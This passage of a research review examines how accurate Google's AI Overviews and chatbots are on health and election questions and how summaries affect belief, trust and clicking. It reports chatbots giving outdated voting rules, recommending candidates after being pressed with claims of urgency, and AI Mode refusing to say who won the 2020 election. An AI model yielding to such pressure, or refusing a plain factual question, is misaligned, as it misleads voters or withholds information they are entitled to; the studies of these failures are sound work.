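Xu and colleagues found the opposite. Their main score for sources runs from 0 to 1 and combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Sources in overviews averaged 0.732, while the ordinary links on the same first page averaged 0.611. Scores were available for 60.4% of the links in overviews and 48.6% of the ordinary ones.

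The choice of ratings doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with factuality scores from Media Bias/Fact Check and still found that overviews did better. The searches were different, though, and Google may have changed how it picks sources between 2025 and 2026.

Much of the advantage probably comes from overviews citing less social media. User-generated content made up 14.2% of the links in overviews and 41.4% of ordinary results. On a narrower list of rated sites, where both groups scored above 0.8, the gap shrank to about 0.01. A fourth rating method, based on how news sites link to one another, showed no clear difference.

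The comparison also depends on how many search results are counted. Xu and colleagues found that the gap reversed when they compared overviews with only the top one, three or five results. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the top five results scored slightly better than the pages in overviews on four of six quality measures. Since people mostly click on results near the top, overviews may have better sources than the page as a whole but not better than the links people would have opened.

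In the Oumi test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of 5,380 sources. Google cited Facebook in 7% of inaccurate overviews and 5% of accurate ones, too small a difference to blame Facebook for the errors.

Better sources might not fix the problem, because Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support for claims were largely unrelated. The overview that denied Yo-Yo Ma's induction, for example, linked to the Hall of Fame's website. A voter who sees an official website beside an overview can't assume that the overview reports it correctly.

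The two studies also differ on whether overviews narrow the range of sources. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to obscure ones. In the other study, overviews spread their citations more widely, with the five most common sites supplying 20.0% of links in overviews but 47.0% of ordinary results.

Aral and colleagues have firmer evidence that overviews are less varied than ordinary results. They measured how much the sentences in an overview differed in meaning from one another, and did the same for the extracts shown with ordinary results. Overviews varied less on every topic, even after a program had rewritten both in a uniform style. Some of this difference is to be expected, since an overview is a single answer. It matters most where reputable sources disagree and the overview mentions only one view.

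### From percentages to billions of errors

News reports turned Oumi's 9% error rate into very large numbers. The calculation is simple:

wrong answers per year = searches per year × trigger rate × error rate

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of Google's five trillion yearly searches produce an overview and estimated 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 616 million a day. TechSpot's figure of more than 57 million an hour requires an overview on every search and an error in one out of ten. The measured trigger rates of 42% for American desktop users and 13.7% for trending queries give much lower totals.

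| Trigger rate | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% (Chandler's assumption) | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 42% (real browsing) | 189 billion | 22 million |
| 13.7% (trending queries) | 62 billion | 7 million |

None of these figures is a real estimate of how many wrong answers Google gives. The search total is worldwide, while the two measured trigger rates come from the United States. More importantly, the error rate comes from questions that OpenAI selected for being hard, and the formula applies it to every overview, including those about football scores and opening hours. If only a tenth of overviews answered questions as hard as SimpleQA's and the rest were wrong 1% of the time, the overall error rate would be 1.8%, and the 42% row would drop from 189 billion to 38 billion. Both the 1% and the assumption that all overviews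 fail 9% of the time are invented.

The count leaves out some errors because Oumi marked only the answer to the question and ignored mistakes elsewhere in the overview. Many of the counted errors will have had no effect, because nobody read the overview or the reader already knew the correct answer. An error about a museum's opening date also counts the same as one about a dose of medicine.

### Two tests on health questions

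Health questions show better than trivia how overviews handle public information, because people act on the answers and the answers can be checked against official advice. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* examined 322 results pages on pregnancy and baby care that showed both an overview and a featured snippet. Human coders found the two inconsistent on 32.3% of these pages. When the coders compared only the highlighted text, which is what a hurried reader would see, the share was 40.7%.

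Most of the conflicts were about numbers, such as how long something lasts. The two boxes gave directly opposite answers in only 1.8% of cases. One of these conflicts was about eating feta cheese during pregnancy, which carries a risk of listeria, an infection that can cause miscarriage. The coders did not decide which box was right, so the study shows that Google contradicts itself but doesn't measure how often overviews are accurate.

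Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised readers to consult a health professional. Among the most frequently cited sites, social media, online shops and other low-credibility sources made up 17% of citations in overviews, compared with 35% of ordinary results. The researchers worded 118 questions in neutral, positive and negative ways, for instance asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe". They found no statistically significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the overview.

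The audit also found 157 overviews that Google had withheld, hidden in the code of results pages. Of these, 16% were largely irrelevant to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content. Google's filter seems to remove some of the worst answers, at least on this subject.

Agnoli and colleagues tested accuracy and completeness more directly in September 2026. They asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI created for testing AI systems. Physicians had written a marking scheme for each question that gave points for what a good answer should include and deducted points for specific mistakes. GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against these schemes. In a check on 3,000 earlier examples, it had agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with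 each other.

Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. About 89% of the lost accuracy points were for leaving things out, so overviews lost only about five of every 100 available accuracy points for false statements. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed, which is close to Oumi's 91%.

Overviews did less well when checked for specific errors. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named an inaccurate or dangerous claim that an answer should avoid, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overview made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases. Even among overviews that had passed the general check, 28% did so. The physicians chose these claims because they expected mistakes there, so the figure does not apply to health searches in general. In emergencies, overviews directed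 people to care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

HealthBench is a harder test for overviews than ordinary searches would be, because it was written for chatbots, its typical question is 31 words long, and longer answers tend to score higher. But the combined score for accuracy and completeness barely changed when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at single questions of up to 44 words. They did not score the ordinary links by the same criteria, so it is unknown whether someone who opened the top results would have got a safer or more complete answer.

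Readers could not use the links to tell which overviews were accurate. Overviews without any source scored about as well as those with sources, and those with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may sometimes answer from its training and look for matching links afterwards, but they can't confirm this from their data. Overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones, although the difference was much smaller for short questions.

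## How well overviews answer questions about voting and candidates

Questions about voting are harder than most trivia because the answer depends on where the voter lives and on the date. Each American state sets its own rules for registering and voting, and counties and towns run much of the process. A deadline that is correct for Ohio may be wrong for Michigan, and a voter's polling place depends on their street address. Legislatures and courts change the rules between elections, and candidates join and leave races until the ballot is final.

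In a May 2026 poll by Caucus AI, 62% of voters said they planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates that autumn, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. Yet most tests of AI before the November 2026 midterms covered chatbots, or combined overviews with other products in a single figure. The most detailed results for overviews alone come from a fairly small study of three states.

### Changed rules and hidden conditions

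ISD's June 2026 study has the best examples of what goes wrong. It tested chatbots rather than overviews, but both write from web pages they retrieve. ISD wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states after consulting current and former election officials. Six chatbots answered each question in English and Spanish, for a total of 12 answers per question.

Several of the worst results involved rules that had recently changed. When Arizona officials can't match the signature on a mail ballot, they let the voter confirm it after Election Day. Voters used to have five business days to do this in elections that included a federal office, but a temporary law changed that to five calendar days for 2026. Every chatbot except Gemini gave the old deadline. In November 2026 that would have been Tuesday the 10th, two days after the real deadline.

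A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania officials can't reject a mail ballot only because the voter left the date off the outer envelope or wrote the wrong one, but all six chatbots gave the opposite answer in at least one language. In Minnesota, where any adult US citizen can now witness an absentee ballot, chatbots often answered that the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

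Searching the web doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes, because pages with the old rule stay online. ISD advises election officials to look for outdated pages and PDFs on their own websites. But systems still have to search the web for current facts about a race, because a model's training ends well before polling day, as Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet*. In ISD's test, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete.

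Other rules have exceptions that a short answer easily leaves out. Utah asks people voting by mail to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them after checking the signature. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained the exception. This is a particular problem for new voters, because people who have never heard of a rule won't ask about it.

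The share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio. ISD chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so a random selection of states would probably have produced fewer errors.

### The States United study

States United, a nonprofit that works on American elections, tested Google's AI Overviews and the free version of ChatGPT in two rounds for *AI and Elections* (2026). Its researchers checked factual claims against official state election websites and marked a response as inaccurate if any checkable claim was wrong.

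| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2025 (Google), October 2025 (ChatGPT) | January and February 2026 |
| States | Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin | Arizona, Michigan, Pennsylvania |
| Questions | How to register; dates of the primary and general elections | The same, plus polling places, mail voting, candidates, swing states and vote counting |
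| Responses | 497 (216 from Google, 281 from ChatGPT) | 402 |
| Google responses with a factual error | 6.9% | 0% |
| ChatGPT responses with a factual error | 8.2% | 0% |

Google's 0% error rate is limited evidence of accuracy, because many of the responses contained nothing that could be wrong. During the second round, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links. States United's published percentages imply that about 81 of roughly 240 Google responses contained a written summary. If those 81 answers were independent, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%, even though none contained errors.

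Luck alone probably doesn't explain the fall in the error rate from 6.9%, though. At that rate, the chance of 81 correct summaries in a row would have been about 0.3%. Google replaced the model behind overviews between the rounds, but the states and questions also changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new model.

The way the researchers counted errors may also have changed. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* cites incorrect candidates and false polling-place guidance as examples of first-round mistakes, but States United lists only questions about registration and election dates for that round. In the second round, the researchers counted a list that left out a candidate as incomplete, not inaccurate. If they counted such lists as errors in the first round, some of the fall in errors comes from relabelling.

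### Links to official election websites

The measure States United considers most important is whether an answer sends voters to their state's official election website. The office that publishes a registration deadline there is usually the one that enforces it, so changes should appear there first. Google's summaries named the state site in 55.6% of responses, compared with 39.4% for ChatGPT.

All of Google's summaries about the nearest polling place named the state site, but only half of its summaries on other questions did. States United explains that an AI system can't match an address it doesn't know to a precinct map, so it has to send the voter to the official lookup tool. When asked about registering, it can give correct instructions without directing the voter to the registration page.

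Direct links were less common, appearing in 66.7% of Google's summaries about polling places and 26.4% of the rest, or about 31% overall. Leaving out the link does more harm to someone asking how to register, who usually needs the official website, than to someone asking for the date of the general election.

These figures probably understate how often voters were shown a link to an official page. States United scored Google's link-only responses 0% for both naming and linking to the state site, because they had no explanatory text. Yet in signed-out searches, those responses contained an average of 1.6 links to state government websites. The measure therefore seems to exclude links in the list of sources, and some summaries that failed it may have had the right link beside them, though a voter would still have had to pick it out.

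### Missing candidates

Google's summaries did worst on questions about candidates. They left out at least one declared candidate for governor in 44.4% of responses, and the rates for two other statewide offices were about the same.

| Office | Google summaries with an incomplete list | ChatGPT responses with an incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 44.4% | 88.9% |
| Attorney general | 42.9% | 35.7% |
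| Secretary of state | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The Google percentages are less exact than they look because they appear to represent only four of nine summaries for governor and three of seven for each of the other offices. If one more governor summary had listed every candidate, that figure would have fallen to 33.3%. The percentages are good evidence that omissions are common, but the samples are too small to show whether Google does better on one office than another.

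Much of the problem was in Arizona, where every answer about the governor's race from the two products was incomplete, compared with 77.8% in Michigan and 44.4% in Pennsylvania. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates from several parties, and more were still filing while the researchers collected answers. An incomplete list in January matters less than one in October, when people are about to vote. States United did not repeat the test closer to the election.

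Omissions can affect some candidates more than others. Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, told CyberScoop that an answer may name the Republican and the Democrat but no third-party candidates, so the voter thinks only two people are running. An accuracy score would not reflect this omission because every name in the answer is correct.

States United calls this a structural weakness, because AI systems retrieve information periodically while candidate lists keep changing. That explanation is incomplete for Google, which searches for pages when someone enters a query. The choice of pages may matter more. Wikipedia was the most common source for candidate questions across both products, and the answers almost never linked directly to a state election site. Google could reduce the omissions by drawing on official filing lists, although these are provisional until filing closes.

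In the second round, the two products gave a total of 3,481 links across all questions. Of these, 41.5% led to state and local government sites, 23.6% to nonprofits that States United considers trustworthy, 15% to news outlets and 12.3% to Wikipedia. The remaining 7.6% led to sites such as Reddit and YouTube or to groups known for misleading election claims.

States United also tried to learn whether Google's answers depend on a person's browsing history. The researchers signed in to an account that had often been used to visit websites questioning recent election results. All 79 responses were lists of links, so the researchers could not tell whether the account would have received different summaries. The sources were broadly similar to those for signed-out searches.

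The study doesn't give a nationwide error rate for voting questions. It covered a few questions in three competitive states, and nobody scored the ordinary search results for comparison. Voters also ask about odd circumstances, such as a lost ballot or a recent move, and those questions are harder than any on the researchers' list.

### A larger study that mixes seven products

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a much larger study. Page Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that commissioned the study. Dewey Digital, part of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, carried it out. By October 2026, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers and about 1.57 million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

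The study covered every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governor. Researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which makes them closer to real searches than States United's standard questions. The questions covered likely winners, policies, candidates' backgrounds, controversies and voting rules. The researchers also tested criticisms of Democratic candidates in ten races, but apparently did not test a matching set for Republicans.

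In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9%, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Across all topics, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Voting questions seem to have been harder for these systems than questions about the candidates, though the 13.9% and 5.1% figures may rely on slightly different definitions of an error.

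Gardner's summary gives no separate error rate for AI Overviews. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about a third of the time, Copilot about a quarter and ChatGPT about a tenth. If all seven products had supplied equal numbers of answers, the other four, including AI Overviews, would have averaged about 7%. The rate for AI Overviews alone could be well above or below that, but the combined rate of 13.9% does not fairly describe Google's summaries.

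The rate for Claude is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had collected some answers through an API, a connection for software developers, where some safeguards may be inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar.

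The sources cited depended strongly on the kind of question. When the researchers asked about attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. The shift appeared in every product, so an overview that uses reliable sources for a registration deadline may use weaker ones for an accusation.

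On 20 October 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey results. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the collected answers had repeated the firm's numbers, across 15 races. Of these, 41 came from ordinary Google results and 33 from Google's AI Mode, compared with 298 from Copilot and 258 from ChatGPT. The counts can't be turned into error rates without knowing how many answers about polls each product gave.

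Most of these answers cited websites that collect polls, and the New York Times and other well-known outlets had also picked up the numbers. A person who followed ordinary links could have found the same false figures. But a summary may present a strange result alone, whereas a table of polls shows it beside several others. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers described a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey, and none of the answers the researchers reviewed contained any doubts about the firm.

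IFPG planned to publish a final report after the election, with more than 300,000 answers and its full method. The report would add most to the evidence on overviews by giving separate error rates for each product on the same voting questions.

### What the chatbot tests add

The chatbot studies don't give the missing figure, but they show which mistakes to look for. In the English half of ISD's test, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were correct but left out something the voter needed, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise wrong. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reported for TIME that nearly a third of chatbot answers were incomplete or outdated, which matches ISD's 29% for incomplete, outdated and otherwise wrong answers combined.

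Some of the errors ISD found could have had serious consequences. Meta's chatbot twice gave the election date as 4 November 2026, a day late. Several answers suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some circumstances in some states. DeepSeek treated 2025 as the current election year in 36 responses.

The full accuracy rate ranged from 61% for Meta's chatbot to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. The Gemini result may not apply to Google's overviews, although Google builds both from the same family of models. ISD reached Gemini through an API, asked full questions and received longer answers than a search page usually shows. An overview might leave out more exceptions, or make fewer mistakes because it is shorter.

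Forum AI found a much higher error rate for election answers, nearly 36%, but it tested news questions, so the result is little evidence of whether a chatbot can correctly explain how to register to vote in Michigan. The company's chief executive is Campbell Brown, formerly Meta's head of news partnerships, according to The Star. Brown hopes the results will push AI companies to give news accuracy the same priority as mathematics and coding. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

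In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) tested the voting advice of five chatbots on New York races while posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. According to Bot Mutiny, all five at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed suitable candidates for the liberal and the conservative, but none did so for the independent.

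OpenAI objected that NPR had deliberately tried to draw out these answers. The test is also a poor guide to overviews, because an overview gives one answer and the user can't press it to change that answer without continuing in AI Mode. But requests for advice do seem to matter in smaller races. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the election wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help choosing when the vote was on a judgeship or a ballot measure. If searchers do the same, summaries may matter most for the candidates with the least coverage online.

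### Why the error rates differ so much

Published error rates range from 0% to over a third, and go higher when researchers also count incomplete or biased answers. Most of this variation arises because the studies tested different products, asked different questions and defined errors differently.

| Test | Product and date | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United | AI Overviews, September 2025 | Registration and election dates | Any checkable claim wrong | 6.9% |
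| States United | AI Overviews, early 2026 | Voting and candidates in three states | Any checkable claim wrong | 0% |
| States United | AI Overviews with a written summary, early 2026 | Candidates for governor | A declared candidate missing | 44.4% |
| Gardner | Seven products, October 2026 | How to vote | A stated fact outdated or wrong | 13.9% |
| Gardner | Seven products, October 2026 | How to vote | A mistake that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
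| ISD | Six chatbots, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| ISD | Six chatbots, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated, wrong or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI | Four chatbots, published May 2026 | Election news | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

The definition of an error can more than double the reported error rate. ISD's audit found 12% or 29% of answers deficient, depending on whether omissions count. IFPG's rate for voting answers was 5.9% or 13.9%, depending on whether a mistake had to be capable of misleading someone. Refusals usually fall outside these definitions. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, describes how AI Mode refused to tell people in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election when they asked in October 2026. An audit that counts only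 false statements would not count this as an error.

The date of a test matters because companies change their products and states change their rules. In early 2024, experts rated more than half of the election answers from five chatbots as inaccurate. One answer, from Gemini, was that no voting precinct existed for a Philadelphia postcode (Fortune, 2024). A newer test may not find a lower rate of inaccuracy, because a test held in October includes rules that changed over the summer.

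A common mistake makes the range of error rates look even wider. States United writes that Google's overviews had "error rates ranging from 37% to 56%" in the test commissioned by the New York Times, but the actual error rates were 15% and then 9%. The higher figures are the shares of correct answers that Oumi found were not fully supported by the cited sources. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) quotes the Times applying the term "ungrounded" to accurate responses.

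### Whether errors have cost anyone a vote

None of these studies could show whether an AI overview stopped someone from voting or changed the result of a race, because the researchers collected answers and did not follow voters. Miyazaki and Thompson wrote after the midterms that AI "didn't decide many votes", but they offered this as an early impression rather than a measurement. Bode and Groome, reporting on a meeting of researchers just before the election, say that fundamental questions about the technology's reliability remain open.

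Many errors would do no harm even if people believed them. A voter who thinks the registration deadline is a week too early will register early. A Pennsylvanian who wrongly believes that an undated envelope invalidates the ballot will probably date it, although one who has already mailed an undated envelope may think the vote is lost. The dangerous errors give a deadline that is too late, leave out a required step or persuade people that they can't vote.

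A voter who sees the wrong date in an overview may still see the right one on a county postcard or hear it from a friend. Counting the votes lost to such errors would require finding people who saw a particular error, acted on it and would otherwise have voted. Arizona officials could start by counting the voters who tried to confirm a signature on 9 or 10 November 2026, after the deadline had passed, and asking them where they had found the date.

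## What randomised experiments show about belief, trust and clicking

Audits can show that an overview gave the wrong deadline, but not whether anyone believed it. To learn that, researchers have to study the people who search. In a randomised experiment, they assign people at random to see an AI summary or not. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the summary. Three large experiments have tested search summaries this way, one each on opinions, trust and clicks. None recorded whether participants voted, or for whom.

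### How far a one-sided summary moves opinions

In April 2025, Xu, Dash and colleagues, a different team from the one that audited trending searches, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025). Each page listed 12 results in random order: four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

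One group saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the summaries from the 12 results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Afterwards, participants rated the topic on six-point scales, for instance from harmful to beneficial. They also said how likely they were to use the product and whether they supported restrictions on it.

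The summaries moved attitudes by about 0.4 points in whichever direction they leaned. That is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who saw a favourable summary would rate the topic more highly than the typical person who saw none, compared with 50% if the summaries had no effect.

The table gives all the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers are shifts toward the summary's position, and an asterisk marks effects that are unlikely to be due to chance.

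| | Benefits summary, compared with none | Harms summary, compared with none | Benefits summary, top compared with middle | Harms summary, top compared with middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25* | 0.27* | 0.10 | 0.17* |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Support for policy | 0.04 | 0.23* | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that summaries affect intentions and policy support as well as attitudes, but that conclusion depends mostly on the summaries about harms. The summaries about benefits had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. The difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance, so it is too early to conclude that only summaries about harms affect these outcomes.

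Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than those in the middle, with no measurable difference on the other two outcomes. The figures imply that a summary in the middle still had half to two-thirds as much effect on attitudes as one at the top. Moving overviews down the page might therefore reduce their influence on opinion without removing it.

The summaries contained no facts that weren't already in the results below them, and participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The shift in opinion must therefore have come from which facts the summaries selected and how they presented them. But the experiment had no group that read a one-sided summary written by a person or a one-sided featured snippet, so any short text that took one side of a balanced page might have had the same effect.

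The experiment also measures what a slanted overview could do, not what Google's overviews normally do. Real overviews may mention both sides, and real searchers can open the links. In the experiment, the links didn't work and the web addresses were invented, so participants couldn't check a claim or recognise a site they trusted. They answered straight after reading, and most finished the study in under five minutes, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

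None of the topics was a candidate or a party. Many voters have firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about sweeteners, but may know almost nothing about someone running for county clerk. The benefits summaries had a larger effect on people who knew less about the topic, which suggests that obscure races deserve the most attention.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which AI argued for a political position to British adults. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about seven points on a 100-point scale. An overview is more like the message than the conversation, so studies of persuasive chatbots probably overstate how much an overview can change opinions. The messages were also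 written to persuade, which an ordinary overview is not.

### What labels and citations do to trust

Critics fear that people trust an AI answer because it looks authoritative. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on 4,927 people chosen to represent American adults. Five of their nine search questions concerned policy debates such as gun control, immigration and taxes on the wealthy, and the other four covered inflation, vaccines, climate change and jobs lost to AI.

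Li and Aral collected real answers from Google's AI Overviews and presented them to some participants as AI search results and to others as ordinary results. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Because the information was the same in both cases, a difference in trust could not come from one answer being better than the other.

On average, people trusted the answer less and were less willing to share it when they thought AI had produced it. The evidence is stronger for sharing than for trust. Li and Aral reran their analysis using randomisation inference, in which a computer repeatedly reshuffles who was in which group and counts how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the real one. Only the overall drop in trust lost statistical significance. In the results for individual topics, trust fell clearly only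 for inflation.

There is no sign here that the AI label makes people more trusting. If anything, it makes them slightly more cautious. This gives some support to the case for AI overviews, but it applies only to people who know where the text came from, as these participants did.

Adding reference links to an AI answer raised trust and willingness to share, and broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. This supports the critics' claim that links make an answer look checked. The effect was clear for inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. One possible reason is that many people already had an opinion on those last six subjects.

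The links reassured participants, who also clicked more and spent longer on the answer than those who saw an AI answer without links. But invalid links produced as much trust as valid ones, so the extra clicking apparently did not expose the bad links often enough to lower trust.

Li and Aral varied the links but not whether the answer was true, so their experiment can show that a fake citation raises trust, but not that it makes someone accept a wrong registration deadline. To test that, researchers would have to give people correct and incorrect deadlines, with and without links, and then ask them when they have to register.

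A smaller experiment gives a less alarming result for bad citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own through the researchers' website. The answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links the software picked at random from other people's questions.

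Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that replacing it with a random one lowered it by 0.27. Trust was therefore only about 0.12 points higher with a random citation than with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

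Random links were probably easier to spot than the invented ones in Li and Aral's experiment. Readers can tell from the address alone that a recipe link doesn't belong with a question about the Moon, but an invented reference can look relevant. The link beside an overview is usually relevant even when it doesn't support the claim, so Li and Aral's result is the better guide to overviews.

Ding and colleagues also found that participants moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. Even this was a limited check, because hovering shows the address and not the page. People who checked trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Those who hovered over a random citation trusted the next few answers no less than before.

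The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears from the reported significance levels, because the analysis treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The answers also came from a chatbot that participants knew they were using. Li and Aral's sample is 16 times as large and their text came from real overviews, so their finding deserves most of the weight.

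### What happens when overviews disappear

Mock pages let researchers control every word, but people behave differently when they need the answer. Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment in people's own browsers, during their own searches, over two weeks. The study had 1,065 participants. For 396, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the browser extension removed every overview and moved the remaining results up. The other 295 were sent to AI Mode, and their high dropout rate makes their results exploratory.

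Over 95% of participants in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change to Google, or that they weren't sure. This matters because people who know that researchers have hidden something may search differently. The extension also recorded when Google served an overview, even if the extension then hid it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

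| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, excluding ads, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on other Google features, per search | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

These numbers come from the April 2026 draft, which put the fall in clicks at 38% and the rise in zero-click searches at 33%. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives revised figures of 39.8% and 34.5%. Both are relative changes, so the share of searches that ended without a visit rose by about a third, or 18 percentage points.

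The extension changed nothing on searches that did not trigger an overview. The two groups clicked at nearly the same rate on those searches, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

The effect across all searches is smaller because most searches had no overview. People made an average of 0.52 clicks per search with overviews on and 0.64 with them hidden, a fall of about 19%. This figure is a better starting point than 39.8% for estimating the total loss of visits from Google on desktop computers.

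Google says that people search more when they have overviews, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear change. People made an average of 98 searches with overviews and 93 without, but the margin of error was about 17 searches either way, so a sizeable increase is still possible. Participants with overviews still clicked less in total, making about 16 clicks from the affected searches over the two weeks, 7.6 fewer than those without.

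The fall in clicks supports the critics, but the experiment also weakens their assumption that an overview replaces the comparison of several sources. When the extension hid the overview, people still made only 0.61 clicks per search, and 54% of searches ended without any, so most people were not comparing sources anyway. The overview usually replaced a single visit, or the few seconds someone might have spent reading the extracts under the links.

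The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, receiving 0.12 per search when an overview sat at the top of the page and 0.23 when the overview was hidden. If the same were true of searches about voting, a state election office listed first would lose about half its visits from those searches. But Agarwal and Sen's draft gives no separate figures for voting, and people may be more likely to click on an official website when they could lose their vote by making a mistake.

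Overviews lower down the page made no difference to clicking. People clicked 0.68 times with them and 0.69 times without. This seems to conflict with the mock-page experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, in which placement had a modest effect on opinions. However, that experiment assigned the position at random, while Google chose it in Agarwal and Sen's study. Google may put overviews lower for searches where people want to visit a website anyway, so moving an overview down might restore fewer clicks than these numbers suggest.

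### Better clicks and happier searchers?

Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in how long visits to websites lasted or how often people came straight back to Google. This counts against Google's main defence, that overviews remove low-value visits and leave the useful ones. If that were so, the remaining visits should have lasted longer and fewer people should have come straight back. Links inside overviews brought in only about 8% of all clicks, so being cited did little to replace the visits that websites lost.

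People did not seem to miss the overviews. In a survey at the end of Agarwal and Sen's study, the groups with and without overviews both gave Google about four out of five for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. Google has reported higher satisfaction among people with overviews, but it has a commercial interest in the result, and Agarwal and Sen assigned people to the two groups at random.

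The survey could still have missed a real benefit. It asked about Google in general after two weeks, and more than half of the searches would have had no overview in either group. Someone who got quick help with three searches might still give Google the same overall score. People who didn't notice any change were also unlikely to report a change in satisfaction.

Defenders of AI overviews claim saving time as one of the main benefits. Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered time on the results page as a main outcome, but the April draft of their paper, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, did not yet report it. If people with overviews finished sooner and were just as satisfied, that would count in favour of the feature even though websites lost visits.

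Satisfaction is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people can be happy with a wrong answer. Agarwal and Sen did not ask participants what they had learned. Researchers could use the same extension to hide overviews from half of a group in October, then ask everyone when, where and how to vote. That would test what matters most in an election, whether overviews leave people correctly informed about voting.

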